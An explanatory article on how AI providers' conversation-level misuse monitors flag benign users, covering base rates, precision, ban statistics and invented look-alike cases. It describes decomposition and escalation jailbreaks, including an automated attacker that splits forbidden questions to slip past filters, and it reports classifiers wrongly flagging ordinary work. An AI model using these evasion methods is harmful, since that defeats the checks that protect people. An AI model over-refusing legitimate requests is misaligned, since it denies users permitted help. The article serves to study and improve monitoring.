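# False positives and base rates when AI providers flag benign users whose questions resemble escalation

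## What is conversation-level flagging, and when is a flag a false positive?

Conversation-level flagging is a way for AI chatbot providers to detect misuse. A monitor, separate from the model that answers the user, scores the whole conversation for signs that the user wants help with something harmful. If the score reaches a set threshold, the monitor flags the conversation. A flag can lead to a second automated check, a blocked answer, human review or a banned account.

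Providers also run filters that judge one message at a time. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check prompts, answers and uploaded files for harmful content. Such filters can miss a harmful request that a user spreads over many messages that each look harmless. Monitors that read the whole conversation are meant to catch these requests, but they also flag students, researchers, novelists and security professionals who ask similar questions in a similar order for ordinary reasons. These flags are false positives, at least in the plain sense that the flagged conversation or user was not engaged in misuse. This definition leaves open what counts as misuse and what exactly the monitor is judging.

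### Attacks that no single message gives away

Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer "How do I scam the elderly?" The user instead asks how people express empathy, how to gain somebody's trust, how to befriend an older person, where older people spend their time, and which scams commonly target them. Most chatbots will answer all five questions, and together the answers cover much of what the refused question asked for. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, calls the technique a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful goal into questions that each look harmless, then combines the answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formalizes the same idea as a harmful intent *h* split into a sequence of sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together suffice for *h*, though no single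 one does.

An attacker can automate this. In the version that Glukhov and colleagues built, a second language model takes the forbidden question, writes a batch of self-contained sub-questions and sends them to the target model. It extracts the useful part of each reply, adds it to its notes, and uses the notes to write the next batch. After a few rounds it answers the original question from the notes, and the target model never has to produce an objectionable sentence.

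Escalation is an ordering in which the conversation moves step by step from general questions towards sensitive detail, as the five questions do when empathy comes first and scams last. One published attack of this kind is Crescendo, which *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes as a series of innocuous requests that reaches harmful content only after enough shared context has built up. Decomposition and escalation often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Self-contained sub-questions work just as well in any order, and many people who are simply learning a subject start with general questions and get more specific.

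Glukhov and colleagues tested how well filters that check single messages work. From WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, they kept 744 questions that at least one of two safety filters judged unsafe when asked directly. An attacking model then questioned larger models protected by such filters, and got no reply whenever a filter was triggered. Decomposition raised the attacker's confidence in the right answers more than PAIR did, a standard method for writing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), and it triggered the filters less often. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* similarly reported that decomposed tasks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

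Making the single-message filter stricter does not help much. The harmful content comes from the combination of messages, so the filter would have to refuse everyone who asks "How do I gain someone's trust?" Glukhov and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that any defence that limits what an attacker can piece together also limits what the model can tell benign users.

### How a monitor scores a conversation

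Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as having a view (which messages it sees), a cadence (after which messages it computes a score) and a scoring function. Suppose a monitor sees the whole history of the same five questions, scores suspicion from 1 to 10 after every message, and has a threshold of 7. In this invented example, the question on empathy might score 1, the one on trust 2, and the one on befriending an older person 3. The question about where older people spend their time raises the score to 5, because the monitor rates it together with the previous three. The question about scams raises it to 8, so the monitor flags the conversation and the provider's system withholds the answer. A filter that saw only the fifth message would have seen a question that fraud-prevention leaflets routinely answer. But a volunteer preparing a fraud-awareness talk for a care home could ask the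 same five questions and also reach a score of 8.

The scoring function can take many forms. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested were mostly general language models that read the transcript, wrote a few sentences of reasoning and gave a score. For the models they hosted themselves, the researchers averaged the scores over five runs. Other monitors match text against a list of suspicious phrases. Probes are small classifiers that read the answering model's internal activations instead of the text. Some monitors rate what the user asks for and others rate what the model does in reply, so their scores can differ a lot when the model refuses.

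Large providers run monitors of this general kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a cascade of two monitors for cybersecurity. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model identifies which category of OpenAI's threat list the model's response falls into, which determines whether the user may see it. Accounts that collect enough flags get deeper automated analysis and, in some cases, human review. OpenAI may then warn the user, remove access to the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

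Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses versions of Claude as classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a flag can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Google takes a gentler approach with its Gemini models. In a statement that appears in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, Google said it warns users first and then disables only the AI service concerned.

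A few flags lead to reports to the authorities. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. In a case described in Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, Claude's safety systems flagged a woman's diary entry, a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and reported it, and she now faces a criminal charge.

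### Counting right and wrong flags

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a phrase-matching monitor on 10,654 conversations, 588 labelled as attacks and 10,066 as benign. The results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Monitor flagged | Monitor did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 534 | 54 | 588 |
| Benign | 121 | 9,945 | 10,066 |
| Total | 655 | 9,999 | 10,654 |

Four ratios come out of it:

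- The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags: 121 of 10,066, or 1.2%.
- Recall is the share of real misuse that it flags: 534 of 588, or 90.8%.
- Precision is the share of flags that point at real misuse: 534 of 655, or 81.5%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real misuse, before any monitor has looked: 588 of 10,654, or 5.5%.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate, here 1.2%, with the share of flags that are wrong, here 18.5%. Both are based on the same 121 wrongly flagged conversations, but the first divides them by all benign conversations and the second by all flags. The researchers took the precision, the share of flags that are correct, as a sign that their phrase list was specific enough for production use. That is a stretch, because precision also depends on the base rate, which here is just the test set's mix of about one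 attack for every 17 benign conversations. Bayes' rule, which relates these quantities, gives a lower precision for any service where attacks are rarer.

The 121 wrong flags fell on role-play that opened with phrases like "you are now in character as", discussions of what AI can do, and fiction with authority figures. Of the 54 attacks that got through, 39 contained only phrases from categories that the researchers had given a low weight, including escalation probing. Giving escalation probing more weight would probably catch more of those attacks, but it would also flag more of the benign users who probe in the same way.

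### Messages, conversations and accounts

All counts in the table are of conversations. Counting messages or accounts instead can change the rates and even whether a given flag is correct.

Whether a flag is a false positive can depend on whether the unit is a single message or the whole conversation. This is clearest in a decomposition attack, where by definition no single message is harmful. If a swindler asks "How do I gain someone's trust?" as part of such an attack, a flag on that question is a false positive when the unit is the message but a true positive when it is the conversation.

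The chance of at least one false flag grows with the number of messages in a conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of benign messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one message in about 18% of benign twenty-message conversations. Real flags tend to cluster in the same conversations, which narrows the gap between the message and conversation rates. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) studies users who abuse chatbots, not false positives, but its counts show the size of the effect on real traffic. The same detectors fired on 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations.

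Account bans matter most to users, but the published figures on them are hard to turn into error rates. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. Anthropic therefore reversed about 11% of appealed bans and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, which would be the share of benign accounts that were wrongly banned. Some bans were for breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, which have nothing to do with what anyone asked Claude. The reversals also leave out wrongly banned users who never appealed.

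Timing also affects whether a flag counts as correct, even when the user is an attacker. In one example transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an AI agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data out at message 68. They treat a flag at message 1 as far too early, and give the monitor credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. This seems right for a monitor that blocks. At message 1 the attacker has done only what an innocent user might also do, so a monitor that flags there will presumably flag many innocent users too.

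### What the written policy forbids

Once the unit is fixed, providers still have to define misuse, which they do in written policies. Three cases show how much the wording matters.

A computing student who wants to understand break-ins asks what a memory bug is, then why attackers like one kind in particular, then how a complex exploit gets past a hardened system. She does not plan to attack anyone's computer. OpenAI's threat list classes complex exploitation techniques as "high risk dual use" (dual-use work is legitimate work whose knowledge or tools could also serve harm). On services where OpenAI retains no customer data, its classifiers block high-risk cyber content for users who have not enrolled in Trusted Access for Cyber, an identity-checked programme for security work. A flag on the student is correct if the policy restricts the material itself, but a false positive if misuse means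 having a harmful purpose. OpenAI's rule for accounts falls between these two definitions, since the company may act on dual-use activity when it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". The student's questions do escalate, but the transcript may not be enough for the monitor, or the person who later labels the case, to tell whether they were heading towards a harmful outcome.

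The second case is a tester whom a company has hired to attack its own network. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids exploiting systems without the owner's authorisation but permits security testing with it. The same transcript can therefore be a violation or legitimate work, depending on a contract that is not available to the monitor. Anthropic says that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and testers can apply for adjusted safeguards. So the safeguard may be working as designed when it blocks the tester's answer, but banning the tester for the same transcript would be a mistake.

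IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports one user's claim that OpenAI banned him under its cyber abuse rules after he used Codex, its coding agent, to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that reverse engineering alone should not lead to a ban and that such blocks were largely accidental. If the user's account is accurate, the ban was a false positive by OpenAI's own reading of its policy. The system card had acknowledged that the monitoring system was likely to flag some important and valuable uses.

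In the third case, the user asks for something harmful and the model refuses. Pramod and colleagues built 1,644 "refusal twins", copies of harmful transcripts that they cut short and ended with a refusal. Where the agent refused at the first harmful step, they counted any flag as a false positive because the agent never did anything wrong. Most of the models they used as monitors still flagged 28–48% of these twins when rating the agent's actions.

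If flags are judged by the user's conduct instead, most of those flags are correct, because the person in the transcript was working through a harmful plan and the refusal does not change that. Anthropic's policy bans deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards, including jailbreaking, and OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to circumvent safety filters among the usual reasons for a warning, without requiring that the attempt succeed. The better definition depends on the flag's purpose. A monitor meant to interrupt harmful actions has nothing left to interrupt after a refusal, but a reviewer deciding whether an account deserves a closer look has good reason to know about the attempt. Under either definition, the 28–48% is not an estimate of how often monitors flag students or novelists, because every transcript in that test began as an attack.

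## Why does legitimate work resemble a decomposition attack?

People learning a hard subject start with questions they already know how to ask and use each answer to frame the next, and people trying to extract something harmful from a chatbot often do the same. A monitor has to work from the trajectory (the ordered sequence of turns in a conversation, judged as a whole), which can be nearly identical for both kinds of user. A benign look-alike is a legitimate conversation whose trajectory resembles an attack.

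Two recent designs show what a monitor might look for. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, compute three signals after every turn:

- Topic drift is the distance between the conversation's current state and its opening. They turn both into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and take one minus the cosine of the angle between them.
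- Accumulation measures how much the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, with more weight on confidential facts.
- Declining refusals measures whether the model has refused less and less over the last six turns or so.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the answering model to assess the conversation before each reply. The model is given eleven cues, including gradual escalation, task-splitting, claims of authority, academic pretexts, fictional or hypothetical framing, and using earlier refusals as leverage. Neither list includes specialist vocabulary, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can still learn to react to it.

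The four conversations below are invented, and the user in each is innocent.

### A student revising for an exam

A pharmacology student asks a chatbot how a nerve signals a muscle to contract, which enzyme ends the signal, and which medicines block that enzyme. She then asks why those medicines wear off while some pesticides and nerve agents block the enzyme permanently, and how the antidotes work. Finally, she asks the chatbot to condense everything into a one-page revision sheet.

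Over six turns, the conversation moves from muscles to chemical weapons, its vocabulary becomes more technical, and the last request is to gather the pieces into one revision sheet. Each of these features has an ordinary cause. Courses teach the general before the specific because a student needs to know what an enzyme does before she can understand what happens when it is permanently blocked. The request for a revision sheet also resembles the last step of an attack, since the fragmentation attacks that Mishra and colleagues generate for testing end with a request to put the fragments together.

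Topic drift is a particularly poor guide because it measures how far a conversation has moved from its opening, regardless of whether it is heading towards harm. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 escalating attacks with 132 ordinary chats of the same length from ShareGPT, a public collection. A weighted sum of their three signals ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen ordinary chat only about 8% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. They attribute this to the drift signal, which rises when the topic varies. An ordinary user who chats about several things can therefore drift further than an attacker who stays on one subject.

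The task-splitting cue has a different problem. Miah and colleagues tell their model to apply it only when "the decomposition itself is the strategy", not to "ordinary step-by-step questioning". That is the right distinction, but it depends on the user's intent, and the transcript shows only the steps.

Some students do escalate in ways their teachers would object to. Mishra and colleagues describe a student who asks for hints, then for more specific guidance, and ends up with full solutions. They suggest that a tutoring service could use the drift signal to notice this and steer the student back, although they have not tested the idea on classroom data. A misuse monitor that flagged the same student would have detected a real escalation, but one toward outsourced homework.

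### A researcher writing a literature review

A communication scholar is reviewing experiments on false news. She asks why people tend to believe claims they have heard several times, when the effect is strongest, and which audiences are most susceptible. She then asks how the experimenters wrote the false headlines they tested, and which designs changed beliefs most and for how long. Finally, she asks for a table of the methods.

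The organiser of a disinformation campaign could use the same table. The scholar needs it because readers of a review judge a finding by how the researchers got it, so a literature review has to move from mechanism to method. In their instructions, Miah and colleagues ask whether follow-up questions "selectively narrow toward operationally risky details". The scholar's questions do, and a review that avoided those details would have to leave out its methods section.

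Her vocabulary also makes her look more suspicious. She uses the field's technical terms because they get her more precise answers, and an attacker who has read a few papers will use them for the same reason.

If she mentions her review, she may also trigger the cue for academic pretexts. Miah and colleagues restrict this cue to cases where the research framing is what makes an otherwise worrying request look acceptable, and where the information would be equally useful to someone with harmful intent, whatever the stated purpose. Dual-use research meets the second condition almost by definition, so whether the cue applies depends on how worrying the request would look without her explanation. The restriction probably protects the student, whose questions are in any textbook, better than it protects the scholar.

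### A novelist who needs realistic detail

A novelist is writing a thriller about a man who stalks a pianist named Anna. He asks a chatbot for a character sketch that covers where Anna lives, where she works and what she does each day of the week, and then for a scene in which she realises that a stranger knows her routine. His editor finds the scene vague, so the novelist asks how the stalker could have found all this out. The chatbot declines. The novelist explains that Anna does not exist and that the scene needs only what a reader would notice, and the chatbot writes it.

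The accumulation signal would be high for Anna because a well-drawn character tends towards a complete profile. For a person, Mishra and colleagues track attributes such as name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. They square the share of attributes that the model has disclosed, because a nearly complete profile is much more dangerous than a few scattered facts. With these six attributes, three disclosures give a factor of 0.25 and all six give 1. The simulated attacks in their benchmark that build a profile of a target also use fictional names, so a transcript about Anna might look much like one of those attacks.

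The innocent comparison conversations were about public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The extraction software found more names and places in those conversations than in the attacks, so the signal rated the biographical questions as riskier than the profiling.

The chatbot refused once and then complied, which under the third signal suggests that the user is wearing the model down. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of simulated users whose first request hides a harmless purpose, counts the same change as success. After an unhelpful reply, the users clarify, rephrase or push back, and the benchmark measures whether the model can move from refusing to helping safely. In one example, the user objects that parody and fan accounts exist all over Instagram and are not illegal. Miah and colleagues have a cue for users who argue that what they want is routine or easy to find elsewhere,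 and this objection seems to fit it. Their instructions also count repeated rephrasing of a refused request as a strong sign of an attack. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) similarly want a detector from the security company Zscaler to catch returns to topics that the model had refused earlier.

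It might help to distinguish retries that give the chatbot new information, as the novelist's explanation does, from retries that merely repeat the request. But *Useless but Safe?* also includes conversations in which harmless users only push back or rephrase, as an annoyed person with a legitimate request might well do. Because its users are simulated, the benchmark shows which reactions researchers consider plausible, but not how often real people react in these ways.

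### A tester hired to break in

A company hires a security specialist to attack its network. She asks what the written permission should cover and how testers find which of a company's systems are reachable from the internet. Her scan finds an outdated server, so she asks which published flaws affect it and how to confirm one without taking the server down. She then asks what an intruder with an ordinary staff account could reach from there. Last, she asks how to rank her findings in the report.

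The middle four questions follow the stages of a real intrusion because a penetration test imitates one. Defenders and attackers also use the same terms for the same techniques, such as "exploit" and "privilege escalation". The resemblance gets closer when an AI agent does some of the work. Mishra and colleagues propose tracking how far an agent's privileges grow, how many data sources it touches and how many of its actions need elevated permissions. A successful penetration test would score high on all of these, because its purpose is to find out how far an intruder could get.

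Only the first and last questions, about permission and reporting, point to legitimate work. An intruder who knew that monitors counted them as evidence of that could ask them too.

### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

All four users could explain what they are doing, but the explanation would help them little. A stated purpose is evidence of innocence only to the extent that innocent users state one more often than attackers do. If 40% of each group mention a thesis, the mention doesn't change the odds that a user is an attacker.

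Attackers do state purposes, at least in simulation. Miah and colleagues ran five automated attack methods to produce 4,000 conversations and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the cues in them. Academic pretexts appeared in most conversations from Crescendo, the escalating attack described earlier, because its abstract opening question is plausible only as research. They were most common in ICON, a method that places the harmful request inside forged documents. X-Teaming, which plans a persona and a context before each attack, often used fictional framing and claims of authority. Language models wrote these attacks, and real attackers may be less thorough, so the frequencies may not hold in real traffic. But anyone can claim a purpose, and a monitor that reads only the transcript cannot check the claim. A monitor that was more lenient toward users who made such claims would also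 give attackers a reason to make them more often.

Miah and colleagues tell their model not to lower its suspicion score merely because a user presents a request as academic, fictional or journalistic. This prevents attackers from lowering their score with a false explanation, but it also means that an honest explanation has little effect.

The stated purpose is more useful as something to compare the questions with. The model must judge whether a reasonable person with that purpose would ask these questions in this order. The pharmacology student's questions fit her account, but they would not if she skipped the antidotes and asked where to buy the chemicals unnoticed. The model then scores the innocent and hostile readings separately, each from 1 to 10, so a conversation can be plausible under both. In such cases it can give a limited answer instead of choosing between full help and refusal.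 A careful attacker can still pick a purpose that fits the questions, and the literature review shows how easy that is for some topics.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

The examples so far are invented or simulated. Evidence from real users comes from *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a study Anthropic published in December 2024 of how people used its Claude models. *Clio* describes a system that uses language models to summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group, so that analysts can study patterns without reading the chats.

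They used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Taking a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer service, they had a Claude model give each one a concern score from 1 to 5. For each cluster they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags and low concern scores were candidates for false positives, and several turned out to hold harmless conversations:

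- People who asked for help with résumés and job applications often triggered the classifiers. The researchers suspect that the personal details in these documents resembled the targeting and tracking of individuals, which Anthropic's policy bans.
- Programming questions that touched on security or networking produced wrong flags in several clusters.
- Conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures often looked harmful to the classifiers. The researchers' made-up illustration is a character sheet with armour, hit points and the damage done by a flaming sword.
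- People choosing profile pictures and headshots also got more flags than their conversations warranted.

These mistakes match two of the signals in the invented examples, accumulated personal facts in the résumés and vocabulary in the game statistics. The programming questions most resemble the penetration tester example, although the study does not report how many of the people who asked them worked in security. None of the four findings clearly depends on the order of the questions, so they show that innocent content can trigger a classifier but not how often an innocent escalation does.

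Tamkin and colleagues list two clusters involving fiction or role-play as possible cases of too few flags, because the concern scores were high and Anthropic's policy prohibits sexually explicit content. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Neither figure is a false-positive rate for fiction writers.

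The researchers treated the concern score as the truth, so a flag counted as wrong when a second model's assessment contradicted it. Nobody asked the users what they were doing. If both models misclassified a conversation in the same way, the comparison would not have shown the error. The study also gives no overall false-positive rate, covers only the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, and describes classifiers that Anthropic has probably changed since.

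Its usage figures do show that the innocent groups are large, with writing, research and education each making up between 6% and 10% of the conversations. Even if only a small fraction of these resembled an attack, there would be many look-alikes. Some also turn up when a provider selects conversations by subject. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic's staff used Clio on conversations related to American politics and found people getting help with academic data analysis and research, alongside clusters that needed closer review.

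### How researchers build benign look-alikes

Real conversations are private and lack reliable labels, so researchers who test monitors usually write or generate innocent ones. Everyday topics are the easiest choice. The early tests in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* used 183 benign conversations written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The researchers concluded that this set made their detector look better than it was, because the conversations were unrealistic and did not match the attacks in length. They kept the set for comparison, but their realistic reference was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public corpus of chatbot logs, sampled to match the attacks in length.

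In CoSafe, a public dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, every escalating attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one. A program could separate the two perfectly by counting turns, so a high score on this dataset may not show that a detector recognizes escalation.

They built their own benchmark, CRA-Bench, to remove such shortcuts. Its first version has 600 attacks and 600 "benign twins" on the same topics. Every conversation has eight user turns, so neither length nor subject reveals which ones are attacks. The attacks fall into three families: splitting up a forbidden request, wearing down refusals, and collecting facts about a target. A later version adds two more families. In one, the attacker gradually talks the model into an unrestricted persona, and the twin sets up the same persona for creative requests. In the other, the attacker hides a harmful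 question among long harmless ones, and the twin covers the same topics without that question.

The first version filled in just 75 templates, which a monitor could have memorised. Mishra and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write eight paraphrases of each. The most frequent user message then appeared 36 times, down from 200. One of their detectors got noticeably worse on the paraphrased version, so part of its earlier success had come from recognising the templates' wording.

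For attacks that split up a request, however, the twins are imperfect stand-ins for students and researchers. The instructions for generating them ask for the same length and surface form as the attacks, but in a conversation that does not accumulate. A monitor can therefore pass the test by detecting accumulation. The pharmacology student's questions accumulate too, so her conversation is closer to the benchmark's attacks than to their twins.

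Miah and colleagues built conversations that approximate those of benign users whose questions seem to escalate. They took 600 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for testing whether models refuse too much, and kept only prompts that a language model had confirmed a well-behaved chatbot must answer. For each prompt, they generated up to three earlier exchanges that escalate step by step towards it, as an attack would.

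The final request in each escalating dialogue is unambiguously fine because the researchers discarded every prompt that was not. That filter removes the cases that are hard in practice, such as the scholar's table of methods or the tester's question about the outdated server. The dialogues also have only three exchanges before the final request, fewer than a user would have in an afternoon of revision. Miah and colleagues trained their model on these dialogues but measured its unnecessary refusals on single prompts, so their results provide little evidence about escalating conversations.

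Conversations with real people avoid some of these problems but add another. WildChat contains real jailbreaks as well as innocent discussion of sensitive subjects, so a correctly detected jailbreak may be counted as a false positive. Public chats may also differ from work in a lab, a classroom or a security firm. Mishra and colleagues say they have not validated their false-positive figures on customer logs, agent traces or tutoring sessions.

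### What could tell the groups apart

The answers in the transcript are evidence too. Miah and colleagues distinguish a worrying conversation from one the model should decline by asking whether a natural, helpful reply would have to contain harmful material. This test helps the novelist, because readers have to believe that the stalker found Anna but do not need instructions for doing it. It works less well against decomposition, where a monitor would have to judge what the answers reveal together and how much that gives the user beyond an ordinary textbook. Some detectors also leave out the latest answer. Hu and colleagues drop the model's final reply before scoring, which they describe as common practice in moderation.

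The answers the penetration tester wants don't show whether her work is legitimate, since an intruder would want the same ones. Her contract with the company would show that it is, and the scholar's earlier publications or the student's enrolment might help in their cases. These facts lie outside the chat, but a provider can learn some of them by checking who its users are, as a later section discusses. Context can also count against a user. Tamkin and colleagues describe many accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and only an investigation of the accounts showed that they were working together.

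The groups would be easiest to tell apart by what they do with the answers. The scholar publishes a review and the campaign organiser publishes false headlines, possibly from identical tables. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot determine a user's intentions with certainty and covers only the conversations, not what people do afterwards. Any monitor that reads only chats has the same limits. If misuse is defined by harmful purpose, a provider may therefore never find out whether a particular flag was a false positive.

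## How rare is real misuse, and what is a flag worth as a result?

A provider can estimate what share of its flags are right even when it cannot tell whether a particular flag is. The estimate requires the monitor's recall, its false-positive rate, and the base rate of misuse. Researchers can measure recall and the false-positive rate, at least roughly, on conversations with known labels. The base rate has to come from live traffic, where nobody knows the labels, and the figures that providers publish don't measure it.

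### What providers publish

Anthropic regularly publishes the number of accounts it has banned. Its February 2025 transparency report covers the second half of 2024, and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 reports each add six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
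| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the six months before. More users, more bulk-registered accounts, stricter enforcement and more actual misuse could each explain part of the rise, and Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason. The stated grounds also widened from violations of the Usage Policy in the two 2025 reports to include the terms of service and the rules on supported regions in the two 2026 reports. The reports don't include the total number of accounts, so readers can't use them to work out what share Anthropic bans.

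About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled from the first to the second. This suggests that either the bans became less accurate or the reviewers became more lenient.

A much smaller number comes from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the accounts were used to prepare an attack, for instance by writing malware, and 54 were used to move around inside a network that the attacker had already broken into. These are probably the best-documented cases of misuse that any provider has counted, but Anthropic calls them "just a subset" of its bans, selected because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. The count is therefore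 a minimum for one kind of misuse, and it depends on how many cases investigators had the time and evidence to work through.

Case reports are even less useful for estimating how common misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage and a data-theft gang. Anthropic says these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable examples it has found.

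Other figures describe the share of traffic that safeguards affect. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests. OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks* says the company expects its cyber safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic", and *Cyber Safety*, its page on the coding agent Codex, says "a very small portion". Neither page gives a number, and both acknowledge that the systems may catch legitimate security work.

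These shares measure how broad a provider's rules are. At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and had a less capable Claude model answer them instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, retrained the classifier, and cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The share of flagged biology questions fell because Anthropic changed its rules, and the number of people trying to build weapons may not have changed.

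The base rate also depends on the definition of misuse. Fable 5 still routes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model because Anthropic considers these subjects dual-use. Requests for that material may be fairly common, since professional virologists make them, but requests with harmful intent are far rarer.

### Why banned accounts are not a count of misusers

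One misuser can hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of secretly sending its own customers' requests to Claude to copy the model's abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Counting misusers by account would therefore count this one actor 5,380 times. Each account averaged roughly 55 requests, and since the requests came from Moonshot's customers, many of the conversations presumably looked ordinary.

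A misuser may also have no account of their own. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to the company, and most of its traffic may have been legitimate.

Ban counts also leave out everyone the monitors missed, and they include people whose purpose nobody has established. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's latest threat report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. One had asked for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute that would give the chikungunya virus new properties. Anthropic said it banned the accounts in every case in the report. Its investigators had far more information than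 an automated monitor has, and they still could not say whether these scientists were misusers.

The base rate for a monitor that scores conversations is the share of conversations that are misuse. Even a perfect count of misusers would not give that share, because a criminal running an automated attack might produce thousands of misuse conversations in a month, while a curious teenager might produce one.

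### Correcting a flag rate for a monitor's errors

A provider could instead estimate how common misuse is by taking its flag rate, the share of conversations its monitor flags, and correcting it for the monitor's known errors. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

Call the base rate π, the recall *r*, the false-positive rate *f* and the flag rate *p*. Flags come from misuse that the monitor catches and from benign conversations that it flags by mistake, so

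*p* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π)

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The phrase-matching monitor from the first section provides a check on the formula. It flagged 6.1% of its test conversations, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% and a recall of 90.8%. The formula gives a base rate of 5.5%, which matches the share of attacks in that test set. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when *r* equals *f*, because a test that flags true cases and everyone else at the same rate gives no information about how many true cases there are.

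*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to apply this correction to language models that grade other models' work, with *r* and *f* estimated from a smaller set of cases with known labels. A provider could in principle do the same with a misuse monitor.

The formula for estimating misuse from the flag rate becomes unreliable when misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are misuse, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 misuse conversations and 9,999 benign ones, so its flag rate is 1.0089%. With the exact error rates, the formula returns 100 misuse conversations, but this result depends on the 0.0089 percentage points by which the flag rate exceeds the false-positive rate. A false-positive rate estimated from 10,000 labelled benign conversations would typically be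 off by about 0.1 percentage points in either direction. With an estimate of 0.9%, the formula would give about 1,200 misuse conversations, and with 1.1% it would give a negative number.

The estimate turns negative, and therefore meaningless, whenever the flag rate is below the false-positive rate, a known limitation listed in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024). The usual remedy is to set it to zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to judge whether items from different peer reviews were similar, and it wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%). The paper therefore sets its corrected estimate to zero whenever the model matched less than 3.2% of pairs. That rule is reasonable for something as common as overlap between reviews, but for misuse, with a base rate well below 1%, it would return zero almost every time.

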